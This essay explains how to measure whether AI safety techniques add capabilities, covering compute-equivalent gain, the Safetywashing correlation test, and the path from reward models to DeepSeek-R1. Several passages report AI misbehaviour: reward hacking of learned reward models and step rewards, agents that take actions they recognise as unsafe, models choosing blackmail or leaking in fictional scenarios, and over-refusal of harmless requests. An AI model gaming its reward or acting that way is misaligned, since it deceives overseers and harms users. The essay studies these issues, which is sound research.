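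OpenAI said in its announcement that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which is elicitation. It reasoned that training that uses less than 2 per cent of pretraining's compute and data can't teach a model much new. The argument was reasonable for InstructGPT but is a poor general rule, because the amount of training doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can learn. The argument is also less reassuring now that post-training accounts for a growing share of capability gains, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

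A better check is to give the base model a good prompt, several examples and a hundred attempts at each problem. If it never succeeds and the trained model usually does, the technique has probably added an ability. If the base model succeeds on three attempts in a hundred, the technique has made a rare success common. That may still matter a great deal, because a program that finds a security hole on 90 per cent of attempts is much more useful to a criminal than one that finds it on 3 per cent.

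### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. Five points on a mathematics test may be a bigger improvement than ten on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues convert such gains into a common unit. They estimate how much more training compute the developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique, and call this the compute-equivalent gain.

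The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and record its score without the technique.
2. Record the score of a model trained with the same compute C plus the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Lightman and colleagues (2023), in which a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picks one. Developers can train the verifier on whether final answers are right or on human judgements of each reasoning step. Training on step judgements raised the score by about 8 percentage points, from 52 to 60 per cent. Without them, a model with 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72 per cent, a gain of 20 points. If scores rise by the same amount each time compute is multiplied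 by the same factor, the step judgements helped as much on this test as multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the surveyed techniques, on the tests where they helped, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training typically used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for pretraining. A small safety team can therefore have a noticeable effect on capabilities without pretraining a large model.

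In their survey, Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's fine-tuning improved its human preference ratings as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would have. They got this figure by multiplying a factor of 30 for supervised fine-tuning by 130 for RLHF. They call the measure overly optimistic because the training was meant to increase human preference, and they also say that multiplying gains from several techniques probably overstates the combined effect. The figure shows how well the training achieved its own objective, and it would be a mistake to treat InstructGPT as a model with 3,900 times GPT-3's compute.

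The gain is also more than 130 on TruthfulQA and the two summarising tests, because the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each. All sizes of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to size, and 175 divided by 1.3 is about 135.

The TruthfulQA figure looks odd when compared with the original paper. Ouyang and colleagues found that the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than plain GPT-3 of the same size. If that InstructGPT model still beat the largest GPT-3 on the same measure, then the smallest plain GPT-3 must have beaten the largest one too. In that case, the training didn't raise the score at that size, and the small model came out ahead because larger models did worse on this test.

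Davidson and colleagues give a general warning that a high compute-equivalent gain can mean that extra compute doesn't help on the test. Plotting the untrained models' scores against their size before calculating the gain would reveal the problem. If the line is flat or slopes downwards, the gain has no sensible value.

The measure has other weaknesses. Developers tend to publish results from the tests on which their technique does best. A technique may also improve performance in only one subject, whereas extra pretraining usually helps with many. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and have little confidence in any single estimate. They recommend controlled experiments with one family of models, several sizes, and tests chosen in advance.

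### What post-training adds now, and what safety training costs

People have since used such estimates to describe the whole field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining alone. Including post-training improvements, for which it cites Davidson and colleagues, raises the estimate to more than thirtyfold. Post-training would then multiply effective compute by about three each year. This number is rough because it converts gains on particular tests into a general rate, and the compute-equivalent gain wasn't designed for that. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more cautious, saying that improvements after pretraining can raise capabilities significantly at low cost but that many kinds of algorithmic progress are hard to measure.

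Neither estimate separates safety training from the rest of post-training, and InstructGPT's alignment tax doesn't either. OpenAI was training the model to be helpful on customers' requests and hadn't yet taught it to refuse dangerous ones. The tax came from that helpfulness training, so it is weak evidence about whether teaching a modern reasoning model to refuse would make it worse at reasoning.

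To measure how safety training affects capabilities, a team could start with a model that has already learned to reason and make three copies. The first gets no further training, the second gets the safety training, and the third gets the same amount of training on harmless material. The team needs the third copy because any extra training can make a model forget things. The team would then test all three on mathematics, programming and long tasks, with the same limit on how much reasoning each may write.

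The team should also count refusals separately from mistakes. Suppose the untouched copy solves 80 per cent of a set of chemistry problems, the copy with harmless extra training solves 79 per cent, and the copy with safety training solves 72 per cent. The safety training appears to have lowered the score by seven points. But if five of those points come from refusing harmless questions about explosives or poisons, only two reflect worse reasoning. The team could try to recover the five points by teaching the model to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones, but the other two would need a different remedy.

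## Checking whether a safety score only tracks general ability

A team can correctly measure how its technique affects general ability and still misjudge the safety gain, because many safety tests partly measure general ability too. Suppose a developer trains a larger model, does no safety work on it, and finds that it repeats fewer popular myths than the old one. The developer could announce a safer model, although the whole improvement came from size. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, and it introduces a way to identify the safety tests that make this easy.

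### The test, step by step

The last section compared one model with and without a technique. Ren and colleagues instead compare many different models, in six steps:

1. Give every model the same tests of general ability, and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, tests with widely spread scores would count for more.
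3. Find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call these weights the first principal component. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
4. Score the same models on a safety test, reversing the scale if necessary so that higher means safer.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores. This compares rankings: it is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if there is no consistent relation.
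6. Repeat step 5 with training compute in place of the capabilities score. If nobody has published the compute, estimate it as 6 × parameters × tokens (pieces of training text).

Here is the calculation for five invented models. The quiz tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Misconceptions quiz | Resisting jailbreaks |
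|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | −1.9 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −1.1 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 75 | 0.3 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 0.5 | 45 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 90 | 2.2 | 70 | 70 |

Model E's maths score is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, and its reading score is 1.63 above. With only two tests whose scores tend to rise together, both tests get the same weight, about 0.71, so E's capabilities score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.63), or about 2.2. With more tests, those that rank the models much as the others do get more weight.

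When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On the quiz, only C and D swap ranks, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For jailbreaks, S is 18 and the correlation is 0.1. If training compute also rose from A to E, each score's correlation with compute would be the same. A developer could therefore expect a more capable model to score higher on the quiz, but not necessarily to do better on jailbreaks.

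### What Ren and colleagues found

Ren and colleagues ran the test on 27 base models and 26 chat models, all with downloadable weights. Their twelve tests of general ability covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component accounted for 78.3 per cent of the variation among base models and 70.8 per cent among chat models, so one number per model summarises most of the difference in their scores.

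They write correlations as percentages, so 78.7 per cent means 0.787, and they treat anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the maths parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Among chat models, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 67.5 per cent.

The study's preprint differs a good deal from the published NeurIPS paper. The table gives the correlations for chat models in both, as percentages.

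| Safety test | What it tests | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, with a language model as judge | 78.7 | Absent |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1 | Absent |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 80 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | Counted as general ability |
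| AdvGLUE | Understanding text with typos and other distortions | 65.5 | 68 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 40 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 | 18 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from a stereotype when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3 | 29 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text adventures | −46.1 | 46 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8 | −73 |
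| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 | −87 |

In the preprint, about half of the safety tests correlated highly with general ability. Correlations with training compute were similar, at 79.8 per cent for MT-Bench and 61.5 per cent for Chatbot Arena. Resistance to jailbreaks had correlations with general ability between −28 and −43 per cent, so more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

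The published paper covers 24 base models and 22 chat models. The first component explains 72 per cent of the variation for the base models and 71 per cent for the chat models. The paper has no results for MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, so any figures quoted for those two benchmarks come from the preprint. The preprint was revised on 27 December 2024, after the conference, so the published paper is not a later correction of it.

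The MACHIAVELLI results in the preprint and the published paper are almost the same size but have opposite signs. This suggests that the scoring was reversed between versions, not that the models behaved differently. The published paper concludes that more capable models seek power less, whereas the preprint's figures imply that they seek it more. Until someone checks the scoring, the test is poor evidence for either claim.

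The WMDP result is less alarming than it looks, because a model gets a lower safety score on WMDP when it knows more about dangerous subjects, and capable models know more about most subjects. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues more generally that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. A strong negative correlation between safety score and general ability is useful to a team that removes hazardous knowledge, since a rise in general ability couldn't explain its model's higher safety score.

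Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track general ability more than tests of behaviour do, though they warn against relying on this without measuring it. Consistent with this suggestion, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several groups have found agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway.

### How the choice of metric changes the result

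Consider again the team that wants a medical chatbot to sound only as confident as it is accurate. It might use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the chatbot's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split the score into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

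Accuracy here means the share of right answers among those the chatbot gives with the same confidence. The squared term is the calibration error, which the team wants to reduce. The other term depends only on accuracy.

Suppose a weak chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 100 per cent confidence. Its score is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05, which is much better (lower) even though this chatbot is overconfident. The team could therefore improve its chatbot's Brier score by teaching it more medicine, without addressing the problem the team set out to solve.

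In the preprint, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy among chat models, while a metric that measures only calibration error had a 20.1 per cent correlation. The first figure may not be reliable, because in an appendix to the published paper, Brier scores got slightly worse as capabilities scores rose. Either way, the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. This qualifies Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on calibration, because an improvement is clearly about safety only if the metric leaves accuracy out.

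Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar effect in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight. They correlated at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe. Whether R-Judge tracks general ability therefore depends on which of these metrics a team reports.

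The correlation also depends on which ability tests make up the capabilities score. When Ren and colleagues recalculated that score from knowledge tests alone, its correlation with AdvGLUE was 70.8 per cent. With maths tests alone, it was 37 per cent, which is low by their threshold.

### What the test can't show about one technique

A correlation between a safety score and general ability across models doesn't show how one technique affected the score. People generally prefer more capable chat models, but OpenAI's labellers favoured the smallest InstructGPT because of its training, not because it had greater general ability.

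A team can still use other models to estimate how much improvement to expect from ability alone. In the invented example, the quiz score rises by about ten points for each extra point of capabilities score. Suppose training model D with a new technique raises its quiz score from 45 to 60 and its capabilities score from 0.5 to 1.0. Greater ability would account for about five of the fifteen points, and the other ten may come from a more specific effect on truthfulness. This estimate is rough because ability gained through post-training may not affect the quiz score in the same way as ability gained through size.

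Researchers could hold the model constant when they test a safety method, but Ren and colleagues think such norms are too weak to protect a popular benchmark from misuse. BBQ, for instance, includes questions with a clear answer only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the clear questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with general ability, and that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models. Benchmark designers therefore have good reason to choose measures that can't rise through ability alone, but a careful team can still hold the model constant when it judges its own technique.

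A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the study's authors, raised a more serious problem. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given them more safety training, so a high correlation could reflect that training rather than ability. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive, even though greater ability would not itself make a model safer. The reader added that a benchmark's makers could lower its correlation by choosing which models to include.

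One of the preprint's authors agreed that the correlations aren't causal, depend on the choice of models and tests, and may not persist in later models. The author defended them as a practical starting point, and thought they made most sense among models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family. But models from one family provide less evidence than the same number of models from different developers, and eight of the preprint's 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

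Another reader pointed out that a correlation ignores how much the scores differ. Suppose five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 on a safety test. The correlation is perfect, but a technique that raised one model's score to 80 would still stand out, because no plausible gain in ability could explain it. The author largely accepted this, so a team should report how widely the scores vary alongside the correlation.

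### A low correlation can come from a bad test

A low correlation with general ability does not show that a benchmark measures anything, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation may come from flaws in the data, such as too few questions to detect a small improvement.

R-Judge's headline metric, the F1 score, has a different flaw. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. A team could therefore report progress after making its model more likely to call any record unsafe.

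Weak benchmarks are common. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent came with statistical tests of the comparisons between models, and about half dealt with abstract qualities, such as "harmlessness", that lacked a clear and uncontested definition. Thirty-eight per cent reused existing benchmarks or exams, which models may have seen in training. A correlation with general ability would not necessarily reveal any of these faults.

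### Repeating the test on newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is meant to measure, then checked whether those in a group ranked the models alike. Their results support the main finding of *Safetywashing*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to general-ability benchmarks than to others in their own group. This pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

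BBQ accuracy, for example, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score developers publish with a new commercial model.

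By contrast, general ability did not explain well how often models refused either dangerous or harmless requests. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a team that reports a higher refusal score also needs to report how often its model refuses harmless requests.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by a language-model judge tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks covered different concepts. In one analysis, sharing this kind of judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did. If a technique improves three safety scores that all come from such a judge, the team may have measured the same effect three times, perhaps a shift towards a style of answer that the judge scores highly.

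A team that tests only a handful of models should treat even a strong correlation as a hint, because it may disappear when more models are added. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records in R-Judge and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between MMLU and correctly passing safe records also fell, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

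Wang and colleagues' models date from 2024 and 2025. The results for agents don't suggest that greater ability generally makes models safer. More knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists other preliminary findings in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

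### Working on problems that scale does not solve

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety problem shrinks as models grow, safety researchers should leave it to capabilities researchers and work on problems that will remain. They start from Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" (2019), which holds that AI methods able to use ever more computing power eventually overtake methods that get the most from a fixed amount. In their post, they add that safety teams may have little computing power if AI comes to automate AI research, and shouldn't use it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

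The published version of "Safetywashing" recommends safety benchmarks that have a low correlation with general ability, but safety techniques that raise that correlation. The reasoning is that a low correlation identifies a problem that bigger models won't solve by themselves, and a good technique changes this so that later gains in ability also improve safety. The paper credits RLHF with doing this for toxicity. On CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −25 per cent among base models and 55 per cent among chat models.

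If a safety score correlates highly with general ability today, the problem it measures may have been bound to disappear with scale, or a safety technique may have worked so well that every developer now uses it. To tell these apart when judging past work, a researcher would have to compare models with and without the technique at several sizes.

The preprint also concludes, much more broadly, that "alignment theory" is a counterproductive guide to safety research because intuitive arguments predicted the correlations badly. The results support this less well than the narrower advice to measure the correlations. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena test whether people like a chatbot's answers. If the two scores track ability, they are poor measures of alignment, but that doesn't show that a very powerful system will have the goals its makers intended. Ren and colleagues come close to saying this when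 they write that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture such problems if they do persist.

Correlations also change over time. The paper notes that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and suggests the same might happen with sycophancy. A researcher who had looked only at early models could have concluded that scale would never help with common misconceptions.

Even when scale will eventually solve a problem, someone may need a solution sooner. A lawyer who relies on invented references today gains nothing from a more accurate model in three years. The delay would matter far more if AI systems began doing safety research before scale had stopped them from hiding mistakes in it. Ren and colleagues partly accept this objection. They write that problems that shrink with scale are still worth measuring, and that work should continue where a high correlation doesn't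 lead to a full solution. But researchers can't tell from a correlation whether scale will solve a problem in time to prevent the harm.

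## Tracing who adopted the technique: reward models and interpretability

A test score can show how much a technique adds to a model, but not whether anyone building more capable systems has used it. The main public evidence of use comes from citations and from model reports, in which developers describe how they trained a model. A citation shows that the writers knew of a work, but not that they needed it. A missing citation doesn't prove that they worked independently of it, because ideas also spread through conversations, shared code and people who change teams. Adoption is better evidence, since developers seldom run a method that does nothing for them, though they may have picked one of several that would have worked.

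### Sorting citations by use

A researcher can trace a technique in four steps:

1. Collect the papers that cite the work and the reports on leading models released since. Search for what the technique does as well as for its name, because others may have renamed it.
2. Read the passage around each citation and record how the writers used the work: as background, as a baseline to compare against, as a component of their own system, or as inspiration.
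3. Where the work is a component, ask whether it was essential. The best evidence is an experiment in which the developers removed it and trained the system again.
4. Look for comparable systems whose developers did without it.

Suppose the medical-chatbot team publishes its method for matching confidence to accuracy, and four groups cite it. The first lists it among ten papers on reliable AI, as background. The second uses it as a baseline and reports that its own method performs better. The third, a trading firm, builds it into a forecasting model as a component. The fourth uses only the team's test questions, to find where a new kind of network fails, and then redesigns the network. This last use counts as inspiration, and it could matter more than the trading firm's.

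The last step needs care with dates. If a system built in 2025 doesn't use the component, the component wasn't necessary in 2025. The first system of its kind may still have needed it, and later developers had the advantage of knowing that such a system was possible.

### Reward models, from alignment plan to summaries

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed an alignment plan based on reward models, in which a system learns a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimises it with reinforcement learning. But the abstract begins with the problem that people struggle to apply reinforcement learning to real-world problems because they lack suitable reward functions. Engineers with no interest in safety have the same problem, so the plan had what Steiner calls inherent dual use from the start.

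Two years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers at OpenAI compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage, about a third in the comparison at 6.7 billion parameters.

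Stiennon and colleagues said that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI were part of their motivation, and they cited Leike and colleagues for reward learning. A researcher following the procedure would record a component here. But Stiennon and colleagues also traced their reward model to "learning to rank", a field that had long used people's clicks to order search results, and cited Böhm and colleagues, who had trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019. The component came from several earlier lines of work, and only some of them were alignment research.

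### Verifiers for mathematics

The next link is harder to establish. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wanted language models to reason better about school mathematics. Their system generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier improved performance roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

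A verifier is a reward model under another name, and later researchers treat it as one. But Cobbe and colleagues cite neither the 2018 plan nor the work on summaries. They credit a 2020 paper on collaborative storytelling, which trained a model on human preferences to rank continuations, and a concurrent paper by Shen and colleagues, which applied a similar approach to mathematics. Anyone following citations forward from Leike and colleagues would therefore miss the verifier paper.

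The acknowledgements suggest that the two OpenAI teams were in contact. Cobbe and colleagues thank Alec Radford, who co-wrote the summary paper, and Stiennon and colleagues thank Chris Hesse, who co-wrote the verifier paper, for infrastructure work. The verifier team therefore probably knew about reward models, but this doesn't establish where the idea came from. Shen and colleagues' work is evidence that something similar would have appeared anyway.

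The verifier also left out the human judgement that made reward modelling an alignment plan. A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known answer, so the verifier learned what was correct and nothing about what people wanted. It also had a weakness that would matter later. Test scores rose as the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues think that searching so many candidates turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

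### Rewarding each reasoning step

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final result, while process supervision rewards it for each step. Outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, such as a sum in which one mistake cancels another. Safety researchers worried that powerful systems trained this way might learn strategies that people could not follow, including deceptive ones.

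Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school problems that Cobbe and colleagues had released. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning behind right ones. They treated training on human-written solutions as process supervision, since it teaches the model every step. The table shows some of their results as percentages. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer.

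| Training | Picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only examples in the prompt | Majority vote | 41.5 | Not measured |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
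| Imitating human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Rewarding final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as process supervision, which teaches the steps. This looks like differential progress, because process supervision made the reasoning sounder but hardly changed the score that a capabilities researcher would report. The reasoning figures are noisy, however. The reasoning error rate of 12.4 per cent could be anywhere from 2.1 to 22.8 per cent, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

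Step-level labels also turned out to be less necessary than expected. An outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues thought this surprising result might be specific to their dataset.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions one line at a time, and people marked each line as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The team mostly showed the labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because labels on those would improve it the most. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

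The step-level reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. One doubtful step therefore lowers the whole score: three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 score about 0.41. The highest-scoring solution was correct on 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems, compared with about 72 per cent when an outcome reward model did the scoring. On recent exam questions, which the model could not have seen in training, the step-level reward model scored 72.9 per cent and the outcome reward model 63.8.

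The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step-level supervision. The team therefore ran a smaller comparison with identical training solutions, in which its large reward model replaced the human labellers. Step-level supervision performed better at every amount of data.

Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage in final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's small number of step labels, under 10,000, because their own curves suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. If this explanation is right, the measured capabilities externality would have grown from almost nothing in 2022 to a substantial amount a year later, with eighty times as many labels.

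### A negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues present their result as good news for safety, writing that "process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax." They reason that if a safety method makes models perform better, developers will adopt it for the performance and get the safety benefit as well.

The same six-point gain on a mathematics test can be called a capabilities externality or a negative alignment tax. Whether it is welcome depends on how much safety comes with it, and there is little evidence on that here. The team measured only whether final answers were right. It argues that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but it did not check whether the chosen solutions were easier to follow or more honest. The model that wrote the solutions also never received those rewards, because the team deliberately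 left out reinforcement learning and used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. The team also cautions that the result may not apply outside mathematics.

Jan Leike is the first author of the 2018 plan and also an author of this paper, but the paper does not cite the plan, so a citation count would not show the connection between them.

### DeepSeek-R1 reasoned without them

By 2024 it was reasonable to expect step-level reward models to be an important part of AI systems that reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best public test of that expectation. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and another, R1, in several stages to make it more readable and more generally useful.

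For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules to set the reward. A program checked whether the final answer to a maths problem was right or whether code passed its tests, and another rule rewarded the correct format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

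DeepSeek gave two reasons for leaving learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks. In large training runs, models learned to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up took more computing power and complicated the process. An early version of DeepSeek's report also listed step-level reward models among the company's failed attempts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

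Other researchers ran into similar trouble in *Stop Summation* (2025). A model trained on step-level rewards learned to put its entire solution into one step, because of a flaw in how the training compared solutions with different numbers of steps. In another case, the model wrote no real steps and still scored well. Adding rewards for verified answers helped, although one run with doubled step-level rewards still collapsed.

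These results are strong evidence against the claim that reasoning models depended on step-level supervision. DeepSeek's method is closer to the outcome-based one that Uesato and colleagues had used for comparison. That method, which they credit to Zelikman and colleagues, had already cut wrong final answers from 41.5 to 23.5 per cent in their experiments. Someone who looked only for adoption of the step-level technique, which safety researchers favoured, would have overlooked the method that DeepSeek's more closely resembles.

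R1 is weaker evidence of who came first. DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, so it knew such a model could be built. We can't tell from R1's success without step-level rewards how OpenAI trained o1.

R1 did keep some parts of RLHF. Its training algorithm is a simplified version of PPO, which was used to train both the summary models and InstructGPT, and it keeps a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. But neither part originated in alignment research on language models. PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and Stiennon and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on dialogue. DeepSeek cites the InstructGPT paper as background, for the fact that PPO is widely used with language models. The strongest remaining argument for RLHF's contribution is that it showed reinforcement learning could work on large language models at all,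 but we can't tell from a list of components how much that demonstration mattered.

Late in R1's training, DeepSeek also added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, using judgements from DeepSeek's own V3 model, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. So the company adopted reward models for roughly the purpose their inventors intended, and got the gains in reasoning from a simpler method.

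### Reward models and AI graders in 2026

Developers now choose the reward according to how easily they can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three current approaches: human feedback, rewards that a program can verify, and rubrics. A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria. For example, a contract summary might have to name both parties, give the end date and invent no clauses. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the training system combines the judgements into one reward.

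Reward models trained on preferences apply to almost any task, but they need many comparisons, and it can be hard to tell what they reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are reliable but need answers that a program can check. Rubrics extend to open-ended work, but their reliability depends on the judge that applies them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model trained with rules and test cases where these were enough. For everything else, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a "generative reward model" that reasons in writing about an answer before scoring it against a rubric. DeepSeek trains the same network to write the answers and to judge them. The company says this needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scoring very robust. A model judging its own answers might still overlook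 the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

Other developers train the grader separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score sample answers against a rubric, and the researchers reward the grader for matching the median score on each criterion. The grader is therefore a reward model trained with verifiable rewards, several steps removed from the human whose intentions Leike and colleagues wanted to capture.

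Whether this counts as adoption of reward modelling depends on how broadly one defines the technique. Developers widely use it in the broad sense of a learned judge whose scores train another model. DeepSeek has largely stopped using it in the narrow sense, which is a model of human preferences built from human comparisons. A researcher should choose the definition before collecting evidence, because it is tempting to use the broad one when claiming credit and the narrow one when denying responsibility.

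The gains may now come from elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that post-training introduced no new algorithms, and it attributes essentially all the improvement to a larger and more varied set of tasks and practice environments whose results a program can verify. DeepSeek describes its methods in unusual detail, but it is only one company, and others may still rely more on human comparisons.

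### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so a developer can't simply add their findings to a product as a component. Their work is more likely to influence capabilities by inspiring other researchers, and one such case is well documented.

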